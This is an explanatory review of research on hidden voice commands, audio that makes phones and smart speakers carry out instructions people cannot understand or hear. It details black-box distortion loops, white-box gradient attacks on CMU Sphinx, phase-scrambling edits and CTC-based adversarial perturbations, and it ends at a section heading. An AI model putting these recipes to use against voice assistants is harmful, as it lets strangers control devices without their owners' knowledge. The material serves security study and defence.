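# Voice commands hidden in the soundtracks of ordinary videos

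## What was shown in 2016, and how a device and a person each hear speech

A hidden voice command is a sound that a phone or smart speaker accepts as a spoken command but that people nearby do not understand, notice or hear. It can be placed in the soundtrack of an ordinary video, so that when the video plays on a laptop or television, a phone in the same room picks up the command through its microphone. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, or Google Now in the mid-2010s, respond to sound, which anyone with a loudspeaker can produce. In 2015 Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Cocaine Noodles* that the assistants of the time did not distinguish an owner's voice from a stranger's. The safeguard was that an owner who heard a video tell the phone to dial a number could cancel the call, and a command the owner cannot recognise gets past it.

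The idea became widely known in July 2016 through *Hidden Voice Commands*, a paper by Carlini, Mishra and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, and Georgetown University. The group played distorted speech to two phones, which often carried out the commands. The press reported an attack on Siri and Google Now through YouTube. These reports were close to what the group did, but they were wrong about Siri and claimed more about YouTube than the evidence supported.

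### What the researchers tested

The phones were a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, and the sounds came from loudspeakers in a conference room. Both phones ran the Google Now app, so every command went to Google's recogniser, the software that turns recorded speech into text. The paper reports no test of Siri, but Johnson (2016), in *Covert Voice Commands Can Hack A Smartphone*, quotes co-author Micah Sherr as saying that the group's attempts with Siri gave only "limited access" because it switched on its speech recognition far less readily than Google did.

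The measurements didn't use a YouTube video either. Carlini and colleagues name streaming video as one of several ways to get the sound within a few metres of a phone, alongside office ceiling speakers and lifts. The kitten video example comes from a Georgetown University press statement, *Hidden Voice Commands Could Attack Your Smartphone, Study Shows*. In it, Sherr imagined a million people watching a kitten video, 10,000 of them with a phone nearby, and 5,000 of those phones carrying out the hidden command. These figures were hypothetical. Sherr told Johnson that "a lot of things would have to line up" for a real attack.

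The paper also contains two different experiments, which press accounts tended to treat as one. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know how the recogniser works and can only submit sounds and read the transcripts that come back. The group attacked Google's software this way, and the commands that worked on the phones were hard to understand, though some listeners understood them. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the recogniser's algorithms and all their numerical parameters. The group used this method on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser running on a computer, and produced noises that almost no listener could transcribe. No sound in the paper both worked on a phone and was unintelligible to nearly everyone who heard it.

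Tom's Guide's *Demonic Garbled Voices Can Hijack Smartphones* conflates the two. According to the article, the clips that sounded like static could also trigger Google Now, a result the paper does not contain. When the reporter played some of the group's clips from a laptop to an Android phone, nothing happened, perhaps because the laptop was too quiet.

### Unintelligible, unnoticed, inaudible

Reporters also disagreed about what "hidden" meant. Sophos News' *Rigged YouTube videos can use Siri and Google Now to hijack your phone* (2016) explained it as impossible to understand, which is what the researchers claimed. Johnson described commands that would go unnoticed, and SC Media's *Hidden voice commands in YouTube vids can hack mobile devices* called the signal "imperceptible to viewers".

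A hidden command can be described as unintelligible, unnoticed or inaudible, and these are separate claims. People hear an unintelligible command but do not understand it. A careful listener might pick out an unnoticed command, but nobody remarks on it. The ear cannot detect an inaudible command. A survey of the field, *SoK* (2020), sorts attack audio in much the same way, into noise, clean-sounding audio with a command buried in it, and inaudible sound. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for another. If people cannot write down what a clip said, that supports calling the command unintelligible, but they may well have noticed an unpleasant noise.

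Inaudibility has a physical yardstick. The threshold of hearing is the faintest sound a person can detect in silence. It varies with pitch (very low and very high tones must be much stronger before anybody hears them), but engineers use a single reference pressure for it, which the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives as 2 × 10⁻⁵ pascals. Decibels express the level of any other sound relative to that reference:

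level in dB = 20 log₁₀(p / p₀)

where p is the average pressure of the sound and p₀ the reference. The scale is logarithmic, so every 10 dB multiplies the power of the sound by ten, and 0 dB means a sound at the reference threshold and not silence.

On this scale, the 2016 sounds were loud enough for anyone in the room to hear. Carlini and colleagues measured about 88 dB next to the phones, a pressure some 25,000 times the reference.

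The signal-to-noise ratio, also measured in decibels, is how much louder the command is than the background. In the group's main comparison, the command measured 88 dB and the background noise 73 dB, so the ratio was 15 dB, which means the command carried about thirty times the power of the noise. A recogniser's success depends far more on this ratio than on the command's absolute level.

### From microphone to text

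Carlini and colleagues divide a typical recogniser of the time into four steps, the first of which is filtering. The software removes frequencies outside the range of the human voice and drops parts of the recording that fall below a set energy level. This crude filter passes any noise that is loud enough and in the right band, whether or not it resembles a voice. Vaidya and colleagues concluded that the filter would stop most inaudible commands, so they did not attempt one. They kept their sounds within the speech band and counted on people to ignore an odd electronic noise. Later attackers used ultrasound to get around the filter, and *SoK* lists Alexa, Siri and Google Home among the products that have accepted such commands.

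In the next step, feature extraction, the software cuts the sound into slices of around 20 milliseconds and reduces each slice to a short list of numbers. The third step compares those lists with a model trained on recorded speech. The model assigns each slice a probability of belonging to each phoneme, or individual sound of the language, and then searches for a likely sequence of phonemes. Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, give the word "museum" as an example. It may be hard to tell where the "y" sound after the "m" ends and the "u" begins, but the exact moment doesn't matter as long as the sounds occur in the right order.

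The last step ranks the candidate texts by how likely people are to say them, using grammar and which words usually occur together. Carlini and colleagues ran Sphinx without a grammar, so that any word could follow any other, and for a command to browse to evil.com it sometimes returned "okay google browse evil that come". A ranking step would place the sensible reading higher. It presumably also helps a device recognise a distorted command, provided the attacker picks a phrase that people often say.

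This system usually stays idle until the device detects a wake phrase, such as "OK Google", which makes the assistant start listening for a command. For a hidden command in a video to work, the device therefore has to recognize both the wake phrase and the instruction that follows.

Apple has described how its detector for "Hey Siri" works. A small neural network runs continuously on the phone. It takes in about a fifth of a second of sound at a time and scores it against some twenty classes of speech sound, most of them pieces of the phrase. A running total then rewards the pieces for turning up in the right order:

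F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here F(i, t) is the best total for having reached piece i of the phrase at time t, q(i, t) is how well the sound at time t fits piece i, and s and m are the penalties for staying on a piece and for moving to the next. If the total at the last piece passes a threshold, larger models check the sound again, and if the phone's owner has recorded voice samples, the software also compares the voice with them.

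The threshold is a compromise, because a high one makes the phone miss its owner's commands across a noisy kitchen and a low one lets podcasts wake it. The title *Cocaine Noodles* refers to a spoken phrase that Google Now often mistook for "OK Google". In the Georgetown University statement, Sherr argued that companies have to accept some doubtful sounds, since a recogniser strict enough to reject them all would be too inaccurate for anyone to use.

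The wake phrase also matters for the headlines about Siri. Apple later explained that on the iPhone 6, the model in the 2016 test, "Hey Siri" worked only while the phone was charging. A wake phrase hidden in a kitten video would not have activated Siri on an unplugged iPhone 6.

### What the numbers keep and what they lose

The 2016 attacks exploited the feature-extraction step. The classic features are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, a short list of numbers summarising the spectrum of a brief slice of sound. The lecture slides *Speech Synthesis & Recognition* trace them to 1980 and describe them as standard into the 2010s. Sphinx computes them as follows, in the account that Carlini and colleagues give:

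1. It cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 410 samples, about 26 milliseconds, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. It weakens the low frequencies and fades the edges of each frame.
2. A Fourier transform turns the frame into a spectrum, a list of how strong each frequency is. Sphinx keeps 257 values and squares their sizes.
3. It adds these values up in 40 bands spaced along the mel scale, which follows human judgements of pitch.
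4. It takes the logarithm of each band's total.
5. A discrete cosine transform describes the shape of the 40 values as a sum of smooth waves, from broad to fine, and Sphinx keeps only the first 13 terms.

The whole procedure is MFCC(x) = C log(B‖Ax‖²), where x is the frame, the matrix A applies the shaping and the Fourier transform, B sums the bands, and C performs the cosine transform. The magnitude, square and logarithm apply to each value separately.

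The design accounts for human hearing through the mel scale. A common formula is m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. Going from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while going from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz covers about 20. Equal steps in mels therefore give narrow bands at low frequencies, where people tell pitches apart well, and wide bands at high frequencies.

These steps discard much of the sound, producing only 13 numbers for every 160 new samples, or 10 milliseconds. Squaring the sizes in step 2 removes phase, which is how the component waves line up in time. Adding up the energy in each band hides which frequency within the band carried it. Keeping 13 smooth terms preserves the broad hills of the spectrum, which distinguish one vowel from another, but loses most of the fine ripple made by the vibrating vocal folds, and with it most of the voice's pitch. Sphinx then subtracts a running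 average from each number, which evens out steady differences in volume.

Many different sounds must therefore produce nearly the same numbers, and only some of those sounds resemble a human voice. Vaidya and colleagues exploited this by computing the MFCCs of a spoken command and rebuilding a sound from them. The rebuilt sound kept roughly what a recogniser needs and left out much of what a listener relies on.

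Google's recogniser probably did not use MFCCs. Carlini and colleagues assumed only that it used some similar transform, and identified the software they tested as the version Google had announced in September 2015. *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (2015), by Sak, Senior and colleagues from the team behind that announcement, describes models that take 80 logarithmic mel bands every 10 milliseconds, with no cosine transform afterwards. These bands keep more detail than 13 MFCCs do, but they still discard phase and blur the higher frequencies, and the recogniser understood sounds rebuilt from MFCCs fairly often. The team had also trained its models on speech mixed with noise from YouTube videos so that they would cope with noisy rooms, which may well help them recognise damaged commands too.

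The front end has changed less since then than the rest of the recogniser. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes current systems as neural networks that usually take logarithmic mel spectra as input, though some take the raw waveform.

### What a listener has to go on

The ear and the recogniser both begin by splitting sound into its frequencies. In the ear, this is done by the cochlea, a spiral organ that engineers imitated when they designed the mel bands. But a listener also uses information that MFCCs largely drop, such as pitch and timing. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives the example of "You know what I mean", which is a statement when the voice falls at the end and a question when it rises. A recogniser can transcribe the words correctly without registering the difference. In normal speech a phoneme may last a dozen frames, and Carlini and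 colleagues reasoned that cutting it to about four would barely affect Sphinx's accuracy but would make the words very hard for a person to follow.

An attacker can also exploit a limit of human hearing called masking, in which a louder sound makes a fainter one, near it in pitch or time, impossible to hear. A faint tone that is obvious in a silent room can vanish under a piano chord. Masking raises the threshold of hearing from moment to moment, so a soundtrack with music offers plenty of cover. The faint sound is still in the recording, where it can alter the recogniser's numbers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) uses masking to hide the command itself, in sound files fed directly to the recogniser rather than played through the air. Carlini and colleagues considered a cruder use, a loud noise timed to drown out the beep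 with which a phone acknowledges a command, and noted that the noise might startle the owner.

However, people are more likely to hear a hidden command once they have been told what it says. This effect is called priming. What sounded like a meaningless hiss becomes "OK Google" once a listener sees the caption, and it is then hard to hear as a hiss again. Demonstration videos are therefore poor evidence of what an unsuspecting viewer would hear, and attackers are poor judges of their own clips because they already know the words.

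Transcription is an imperfect test too. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) argue that people often understand more than they can transcribe. For example, someone who catches only "9-1-1" in a burst of noise can probably guess what the phone is about to do. To limit priming in their listening test, Carlini and colleagues made sure no listener heard both the plain and the distorted version of the same command.

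## Commands that sound like noise

The earliest hidden voice commands were recordings of ordinary speech that researchers had deliberately distorted. In 2015, Vaidya and colleagues asked whether a phone could recognize speech in a sound that people hear as some other noise. In their hypothetical attack, someone carrying a phone steps into a lift, the ceiling speaker plays an odd sound, and the phone texts a premium-rate number. They noted that a viral video could play the same sound to millions of phones.

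The researchers expected recognisers to filter out inaudible sound, so they made their commands reasonably loud, about 70 decibels at the phone. The commands could stay hidden only if people failed to understand them.

### Rebuilding speech from its MFCCs

Their program computes the MFCCs of a spoken command, then reverses the computation to turn them back into sound. MFCCs leave out too much detail to recover the original sound exactly, so the program fills in what is missing with noise.

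That alone doesn't hide much. A sound rebuilt from good MFCCs tends to resemble a hoarse whisper, and people follow whispers well enough. So the group also made the MFCCs themselves coarser, by varying four quantities in the computation:

- The length of each frame. The program treats the sound as constant within a frame, so a longer frame blurs quick events such as the burst of a "t" or a "k".
- The step from one frame to the next. A longer step means fewer snapshots of the speech per second.
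- The number of frequency bands. With fewer bands, each one is wider and merges more neighbouring frequencies.
- The number of coefficients kept at the end. With fewer of them, only the broadest outline of the spectrum remains.

Nobody outside Google knew how its recogniser computed features, so the group had to find useful values by trial and error. They changed one quantity at a time, sent the resulting sounds to Google's recogniser over the internet, and measured how much its transcripts differed from those of the clean recording. For each quantity, they found a range in which the recogniser could still transcribe the speech but a listener might not understand it.

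Within those ranges, the attacker adjusts the clip by trial and error. If the recogniser rejects it, the attacker puts some detail back, and if a person understands it, the attacker takes more out. Some phrases may have no version that meets both requirements, but the attacker can reword them. Google Now, for instance, accepted "ring" as well as "call". The attacker does all this before the attack, out of the victim's sight, and needs only one clip that works.

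The group recorded five commands in their own voices: the wake phrase "OK Google" and instructions to make a phone call, send a text message and open each of two websites. Two members listened to about 500 distorted candidates each and kept 105 between them. Paid online listeners then helped pick the ones that were hardest to understand. When the group played the final selection to a Samsung Galaxy S4 from speakers 30 centimetres away in a quiet room, every clip worked.

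The group had already discarded the clips that Google's recogniser rejected, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The test showed that such sounds exist and that patient people can find them. It did not measure how often a phone would respond in a noisier room or with the loudspeaker across the table.

### What the phones accepted in 2016

Carlini and colleagues took over the same program and tested it under harder conditions. Google had improved its recogniser in the meantime, the loudspeakers stood about three metres from the phones, and other speakers in the ceiling played recorded noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. With the command 15 decibels above the noise, the two phones responded as follows:

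| Command | Normal speech | Distorted speech |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 36 of 40 (90%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 30 of 40 (75%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| "Call 911" | 36 of 40 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Distortion did not reduce acceptance of the wake phrase. The distorted version did slightly better than the normal one, but the difference is two trials in forty, which could easily be chance. Manufacturers tune their devices to catch their own wake phrase, which probably helps the devices recognize distorted versions too. Acceptance of the other two commands fell considerably, bringing the overall rate for all three down from 85% to 60%.

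The paper doesn't report how often the wake phrase and a command work in sequence. If the two succeed independently, the chance is about 43% for airplane mode (0.95 × 0.45) and 38% for the emergency call (0.95 × 0.40). At those rates, an attempt to control one particular phone would probably fail, but a video played near thousands of phones could still control many of them.

These clips were still hand-picked. The group also ran the same procedure over a large collection of recorded sentences and sent 27,589 distorted clips to Google's recogniser as files, with no background noise. The recogniser transcribed about 42% of them correctly, which is probably closer to the method's success rate when nobody chooses the best clip for each phrase.

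The "Call 911" clip also showed a weakness in the loop. The group, who already knew the words, believed they had made the clip unintelligible, but nearly all of their test listeners understood it. The group suggested more rounds of testing with outside listeners, which any attacker could also pay for. An attacker who knew how the recogniser worked could instead compute a sound directly from what the recogniser needs, rather than removing detail from a human voice and hoping that enough had gone.

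### Computing a sound from the model

For this white-box attack, Carlini and colleagues used CMU Sphinx, whose code and parameters anyone can download. Sphinx takes the 13 MFCCs of each frame and adds 13 numbers for how fast they are changing and another 13 for how fast that rate is changing, for a total of 39.

Sphinx compares each frame's 39 numbers with a set of states. Every phoneme has three states, for its beginning, middle and end. A word matches when the frames pass through its states in order, with any number of frames in each state. For each state, Sphinx stores eight typical patterns of the 39 numbers, along with how much each number usually varies. A frame scores well for a state if its numbers are close to one of the eight patterns.

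At first the group changed only the way the sound was rebuilt. They kept the MFCCs of a spoken command as the target and searched for sound that would produce them, trying to make this quantity as small as possible:

f(x) = (MFCC(x) − y)² · z

Here x is the frame of sound, a list of 410 samples, and MFCC(x) is the list of 13 numbers that Sphinx computes from it. The target y is the list of 13 numbers that the attacker wants. The formula subtracts one list from the other and squares each difference. z is a list of 13 weights that set how much each coefficient matters. The dot means to multiply each squared difference by its weight and add up the results, so f measures how far the frame is from its target. If every weight is 1, f is the sum of squared errors.

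The search uses gradient descent. The program starts from an arbitrary frame and works out how a small change to each sample would raise or lower f. It then nudges all the samples in the direction that lowers f fastest and repeats until the error is small enough.

Frames overlap, so the program cannot search for each one separately. It can choose all 410 samples of the first frame, but the first 250 samples of each later frame are the last 250 of the frame before, which leaves 160 to choose. With 160 free numbers and only 13 targets, there are still a great many solutions. Gradient descent usually finds a good solution nearby rather than the best one, which was enough here. Most solutions will not sound like a voice, because no part of f favors audio that does.

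Even so, the resulting clips were no better than the black-box ones, probably because the target MFCCs still came from a person speaking at a normal pace and carried enough of the speech for people to understand.

So the group started from the written phrase instead of a recording. They looked up its phonemes and listed the states that Sphinx would have to pass through. Any sound that produced those states would work, even if its "k" had little in common with a human "k". They also shortened each phoneme, aiming for four frames instead of the usual dozen, since Sphinx needs only three, one for each state.

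For each frame, the program then does the following:

1. It takes the state that should come next and looks up its eight patterns.
2. For each pattern, it calculates which 13 MFCCs would bring the 39 numbers closest to it, given the frames already made. (The earlier frames matter because 26 of the 39 numbers describe change over time.)
3. It keeps the pattern with the smallest error, and the 13 MFCCs that go with it become the target y.
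4. It uses gradient descent to find 160 new samples that come as close as possible to y.
5. It records the MFCCs it actually reached, which are rarely quite the ones it wanted, and goes on to the next frame.

Because of step 5, the program can use later frames to compensate for a miss in an earlier one. Working one frame at a time also suits Sphinx, which keeps only the 100 most likely readings at any moment as it decodes speech. Sphinx could discard the intended reading of a sound that began badly, even if that reading would have scored best overall.

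Four frames were too few for some words. In fifteen recorded attempts at "okay google, take a picture", Sphinx recognised the whole phrase twice, dropped "a" six times and dropped "take a" five times. The group gave more frames to the sounds Sphinx kept missing, and it then recognised more than 90% of the phrases they generated.

The final version of "okay google, take a picture" resembles white noise and lasts just over one second. It has 101 frames, which contain 16,410 samples, and Sphinx works with 16,000 samples per second. The phrase has 17 phonemes in a standard American pronunciation, so each gets about six frames on average, more than the four the group had aimed for. At a dozen frames per phoneme, the command would have lasted about two seconds.

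### Getting the sound through a loudspeaker

All this worked when the group gave Sphinx the sound as a file. When they played the file through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone, Sphinx could not transcribe it.

Part of the trouble was that gradient descent treats samples as numbers that can take any value, so it often produced waveforms with enormous spikes that a loudspeaker's membrane cannot move fast enough to reproduce. The group changed the search to penalize sharp bends in the waveform, which made the sound easier to play. The recording still differed from the file, and Sphinx still failed to recognize the command.

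Next they tried to predict the difference. The group played many sounds, recorded them, and gave the MFCC formula new matrices Â, B̂ and Ĉ so that

Ĉ log(B̂‖Âx‖²) ≈ C log(B‖Ay‖²)

where x is now the frame that went into the loudspeaker and y is the frame that came back through the microphone. With these matrices, the program could estimate the recorded MFCCs before playing anything. This brought the sound closer to working, though not close enough.

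What solved the problem was a comparison of the MFCCs before and after playback. They differed, but they rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.97 for the coefficients that mattered most. An error that regular is one you can aim off for, as an archer does in a steady wind. The group therefore put the loudspeaker inside the search. The program found a sound, played it, recorded it, and moved its target by the amount it had missed:

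new target = old target + (wanted MFCCs − recorded MFCCs)

Suppose one coefficient should be 5.0 but is 4.6 in the microphone recording. The program then aims for 5.4 and searches again. The program repeated this fifty times for each frame and kept the best result.

Making "okay google, take a picture" this way took 32 hours, or about 19 minutes per frame, though nobody had to supervise the process. The group then played the finished file 100 times from half a metre away, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times.

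Carlini and colleagues considered the effort acceptable because an attacker could keep using the file on the same loudspeaker forever. This is a problem for videos, which play through whatever equipment the viewer owns, because the search had corrected for only one loudspeaker, one microphone and one large, quiet room. Their conference slides listed the limits of the work. The white-box attack needed complete knowledge of the model and an echo-free room with no background noise. The black-box clips coped with noise and echo, but people could partly recognise them. The 82% result was for a single phrase, on a computer running a recogniser that no major phone assistant used.

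### Simple edits that work on many recognisers

In 2019, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to combine the strengths of both methods in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*. They targeted the feature extraction that comes before the model rather than the model itself. Models differ from company to company, but nearly all of them received features computed in much the same way. If a distorted command and a clean one produce almost the same features, no model that receives only the features can tell them apart.

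The group used four edits, alone or in combination:

- **Reversing short pieces.** They cut the command into tiny segments and turned each one back to front. Reversal changes the phase of the frequencies in a segment and leaves their strengths as they were. It also leaves a jump at every join, which makes the result sound rough.
- **Scrambling the phase directly.** The Fourier transform describes each frequency by a pair of numbers, a and b, and the recogniser keeps only √(a² + b²). The pair 3 and 4 gives 5, and so does the pair 5 and 0. The program swaps each pair for a random one with the same result.
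- **Adding high tones.** Recognisers usually filter out everything above about 8,000 hertz, so they never receive these tones. People do hear them, and loud ones can distract from the speech or cover it.
- **Speeding up the command**, as far as the recogniser will tolerate.

Reversal works because the recogniser drops the phase of each frequency component after the Fourier transform and keeps only its size, so different sounds can produce the same result. The paper attributes this to the transform itself, but the transform loses no information and can always be undone. The distinction matters for newer recognisers, because a model that keeps the phase could in principle tell the sounds apart.

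None of these edits requires a search through the model. The program makes a clip in a fraction of a second, and the group usually found one that worked on a commercial recogniser in fewer than ten tries. When the group could run a recogniser on its own computers, with no limit on tries, it also distorted each word separately, because some words can be distorted more than others and still be recognised.

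They tested ten speech recognisers and two Microsoft services that identify a speaker by voice. Five of the recognisers were online services, from Google, Bing, IBM, Houndify and Wit.ai. The other five ran locally and included Sphinx, two versions of the Kaldi toolkit, and Mozilla's DeepSpeech. The Microsoft services still attributed the distorted clips to the right person.

Abdullah and colleagues report 100% success with the clips supplied as files. This means that they found at least one clip that worked for every phrase they tried on a system, though other clips may have failed.

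The tests through the air are more informative. The group picked the most distorted working clip for each of four phrases, such as "open the door" and "pay money", played it from about 30 centimetres away, and submitted the recording for transcription. Google and Bing transcribed all four correctly, Houndify and IBM three, and Wit.ai two. DeepSpeech transcribed all fifteen clips the group tried, even though it learns its own features from spectrograms instead of using MFCCs. The neural-network version of Kaldi failed on the first set of clips but succeeded on less distorted ones, probably because its training recordings contained little noise. The group's clips also worked on Google's recogniser with a different loudspeaker and microphone, a change that would have required starting again with the white-box method of 2016.

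This was the widest range of recognisers that anyone had fooled with noise-like commands up to then. But the experiments did not include a full attack on an assistant. The group left out wake phrases, reasoning that devices are so sensitive to them that the results would look too good. They also recorded the sound and sent the recording to each recogniser, so no phone or smart speaker carried out a command.

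They also ran no listening test, arguing that hearing research had already shown that people struggle with broken, irregular sound, so a small study of their own would be redundant. The research on reversed speech supports them less than they suggest. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) reviews experiments in which people perfectly understood speech that had been cut into pieces of 5 to 50 milliseconds, with each piece reversed. Most of the clips that the Florida group played through the air relied on reversal alone, with pieces of about one to three milliseconds. Those pieces are shorter than the ones in the experiments, and *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Ng and Lee, 2021) notes that the effect of pieces below 20 milliseconds is not well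 understood. The clips may be as unintelligible as the paper claims, but without a listening test the claim is unconfirmed.

The comparison with the 2016 work is also not quite fair. Abdullah and colleagues describe the earlier attack as slow, tied to one loudspeaker, and possible only with full knowledge of the model. That is true of the attack on Sphinx, but the black-box clips of 2016 had none of these limits and had worked on two actual phones. Abdullah and colleagues added speed and a much longer list of recognisers. They also showed that a few lines of standard signal processing could replace the hand-tuning.

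### From Sphinx to the recognisers of today

The white-box sounds of 2016 were made for Sphinx and almost certainly don't work on any other recogniser. They match patterns stored in Sphinx's model and depend on its dividing each phoneme into three states, which most current recognisers don't do. Sounds made by gradient search rarely transfer even between neural networks. In experiments for *SoK*, the survey of this field, such sounds almost always failed on a second recogniser, even one with the same design, training data and random starting point. Small irregularities in the graphics chips' arithmetic were enough to make the two models differ.

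The 82% figure is therefore no evidence about Siri or Alexa, whose models are secret. But the method could work on newer recognisers, because gradient descent works on neural networks at least as well as on Sphinx, and some very good recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, now have public parameters.

Sounds that exploit feature extraction are more likely to work on current recognisers, since most still begin by computing a mel spectrum. But these recognisers keep more detail than Sphinx did, so a command rebuilt from a very coarse summary will resemble speech less closely in their features than it did in Sphinx's. Whether they transcribe it anyway depends on what kinds of distortion they learned to handle in training, which is hard to predict from their design.

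A hidden command also works only if the recogniser can understand distorted speech that people can't, and the evidence for this is mixed. Adolfi and colleagues tested several neural recognisers on speech that they had reversed in pieces, sped up or otherwise distorted. The recognisers mostly succeeded and failed at about the same points as people. Both do badly, for example, once speech runs at about four times its normal speed. If recognisers fail where listeners do, reversing or speeding up speech is unlikely to hide a command. Similarly, Ng and Lee's recognisers made more errors on speech reversed in pieces of 5 milliseconds than of 20, so the very short pieces that might make speech unintelligible to a listener also make it harder to recognise automatically.

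Machines and people also evidently still use timing differently. The attack on Sphinx exploited timing. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), changes of speaking rate that helped people listening in a second language did not help Whisper, which did best with speech slowed evenly or not slowed at all. This difference does not help an attacker, who needs timing that helps the machine and hinders the person.

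Tests on whispered speech may also indicate how well recognisers handle noise-like commands, since a whisper, like a sound rebuilt from MFCCs, has no pitch. The dictation systems tested in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) got at most 2.5% of words wrong in normal speech. On whispered speech, two of them had error rates of 30.5% and 34.7%, and four systems left out words. Some words were lost before they reached the recogniser, in software that decides whether a sound is speech. A noise-like command might be lost in the same way. But the test used only 16 whispered clips, and whispers are quiet, while a command in a video can be louder.

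Nobody seems to have published a test of the original clips on the assistants of 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested a newer method of the same kind on commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and the Chinese company iFLYTEK. The method uses a text-to-speech program, which first converts text into a list of numbers representing what is to be said and then turns those numbers into sound. *ALIF* alters the numbers so that the voice is as garbled as possible while the recogniser still returns the right words.

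The best version of this method used feedback from the recogniser, with about 35 queries per clip. It worked on 96% of the targets when the clips were supplied as files, and on 81% when they were played from a loudspeaker 15 centimetres from the microphone. The group then played clips made for Amazon's and Microsoft's online recognisers to an Amazon Echo Dot and to Cortana, Microsoft's assistant for computers. With the best settings, the Echo Dot accepted eight out of ten commands and Cortana accepted seven out of twelve.

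Those scores are generous. A command counted as a success if the assistant understood it once in ten plays, 15 centimetres is much closer than most phones are to a television, and none of the commands was a wake phrase. The garbling was also incomplete, since native English speakers in a small listening test could still understand a fair part of what they heard.

Companies retrain their recognisers without notice, and an update can make an attacker's clip useless. Cheng and colleagues kept a set of working clips from October 2022 and tried them again three months later. Amazon's recogniser still accepted all of them, Tencent's 94%, Microsoft's 92% and iFLYTEK's 74%. The group thinks the clips lasted because they sit well inside the region that the recogniser assigns to the command, whereas many other attacks stop at its edge, where a small change in the model is enough to make them fail.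 Three months is a short time, but a popular video gets most of its views in about that time.

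## Commands hidden under music or speech

The 2016 commands sounded like noise, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether a command could sound like music. The difference matters for videos because a song in the middle of a kitten clip wouldn't seem odd, as static would.

In 2018, several groups modified ordinary recordings instead of building sounds from nothing. They added a perturbation, a small change that alters the recogniser's output. Ideally, people hear only the original recording while the recogniser transcribes a command.

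### Making the target text the likeliest transcript

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, with full knowledge of its parameters. The 2016 paper, which both had worked on, attacked Sphinx by building a sound one frame at a time, whereas the new attack adjusts a whole recording at once. It works back through the neural network and the MFCCs to calculate how each sample affects the text, and searches for the quietest change that produces the text the attacker wants.

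Gradient descent can't solve the problem in that form. A transcript either matches the target or it doesn't, so the program gets no credit for a change that brings the recogniser halfway there. Carlini and Wagner replaced the all-or-nothing condition with a score that improves gradually:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ below a limit τ

Here x is the original recording, δ is the perturbation and t is the target text. ‖δ‖² is the perturbation's energy, the sum of its squared samples. The loss ℓ is small when the recogniser assigns t a high probability, and c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation quiet and making t likely. Each time the program finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the limit τ and searches again, until it can't find a quieter one.

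The loss has to account for timing. DeepSpeech splits each second of audio into 50 frames and, for each frame, assigns a probability to each letter, the space and a "blank" that stands for no letter. People speak fewer than 50 letters a second, so DeepSpeech turns the sequence of symbols into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. For example, "n n o" and "n blank o" both spell "no".

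Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, is a loss built on that rule. It considers every sequence of symbols that spells the target, multiplies the probabilities along each sequence, adds up the products and takes the negative logarithm of the total. Suppose the target is "no", the recording has only three frames, and the recogniser gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Frame | n | o | blank |
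|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five sequences spell "no". The most likely is "n blank o", at 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168. The others are "n n o" and "n o o" at 0.126 each, "blank n o" at 0.063 and "n o blank" at 0.036. Their probabilities add up to 0.519, so the loss is −ln 0.519, or about 0.66. The loss would be zero if the recogniser were certain of "no". The attacker doesn't have to decide when each letter of the command should occur, because making any of the five sequences more likely lowers the loss.

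Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips of speech and chose ten wrong sentences for each. DeepSpeech returned the chosen sentence, letter for letter, every time. On average the perturbation was 31 dB below the recording, by this measure:

difference in dB = 20 log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x)

At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak amplitude is 10^(−20/20), or one tenth, of the original audio's. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation has one hundredth of the power. At −31 dB, its peak amplitude is about one thirty-fifth of the original's.

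Commands were harder to hide in five-second clips of classical music, where the search took longer and the perturbation averaged 20 dB below the music, or a tenth of its amplitude. Speech is easier to use because it already contains sounds that the command can reuse, whereas in music with no singing the perturbation has to supply all the speech sounds. The speech that the command can't reuse can be silenced with a very quiet perturbation. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech transcribe a spoken sentence as nothing with a perturbation more than 45 dB below it.

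Longer commands need louder distortion, by about 0.1 dB for each extra character. The upper limit is one character per frame, or 50 a second, and the attack still worked at that rate, with distortion at −18 dB. A refined loss function, which stops changing the audio for a letter once that letter is the recogniser's first choice, lowered the average distortion for speech to −38 dB, but it worked reliably only when DeepSpeech used its simplest method of choosing the text.

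Random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech stopped these perturbations from producing the hidden sentence. Carlini and Wagner could make perturbations that resisted such noise, but these were about 10 dB louder, and none of their recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker.

### Merging a command into a song

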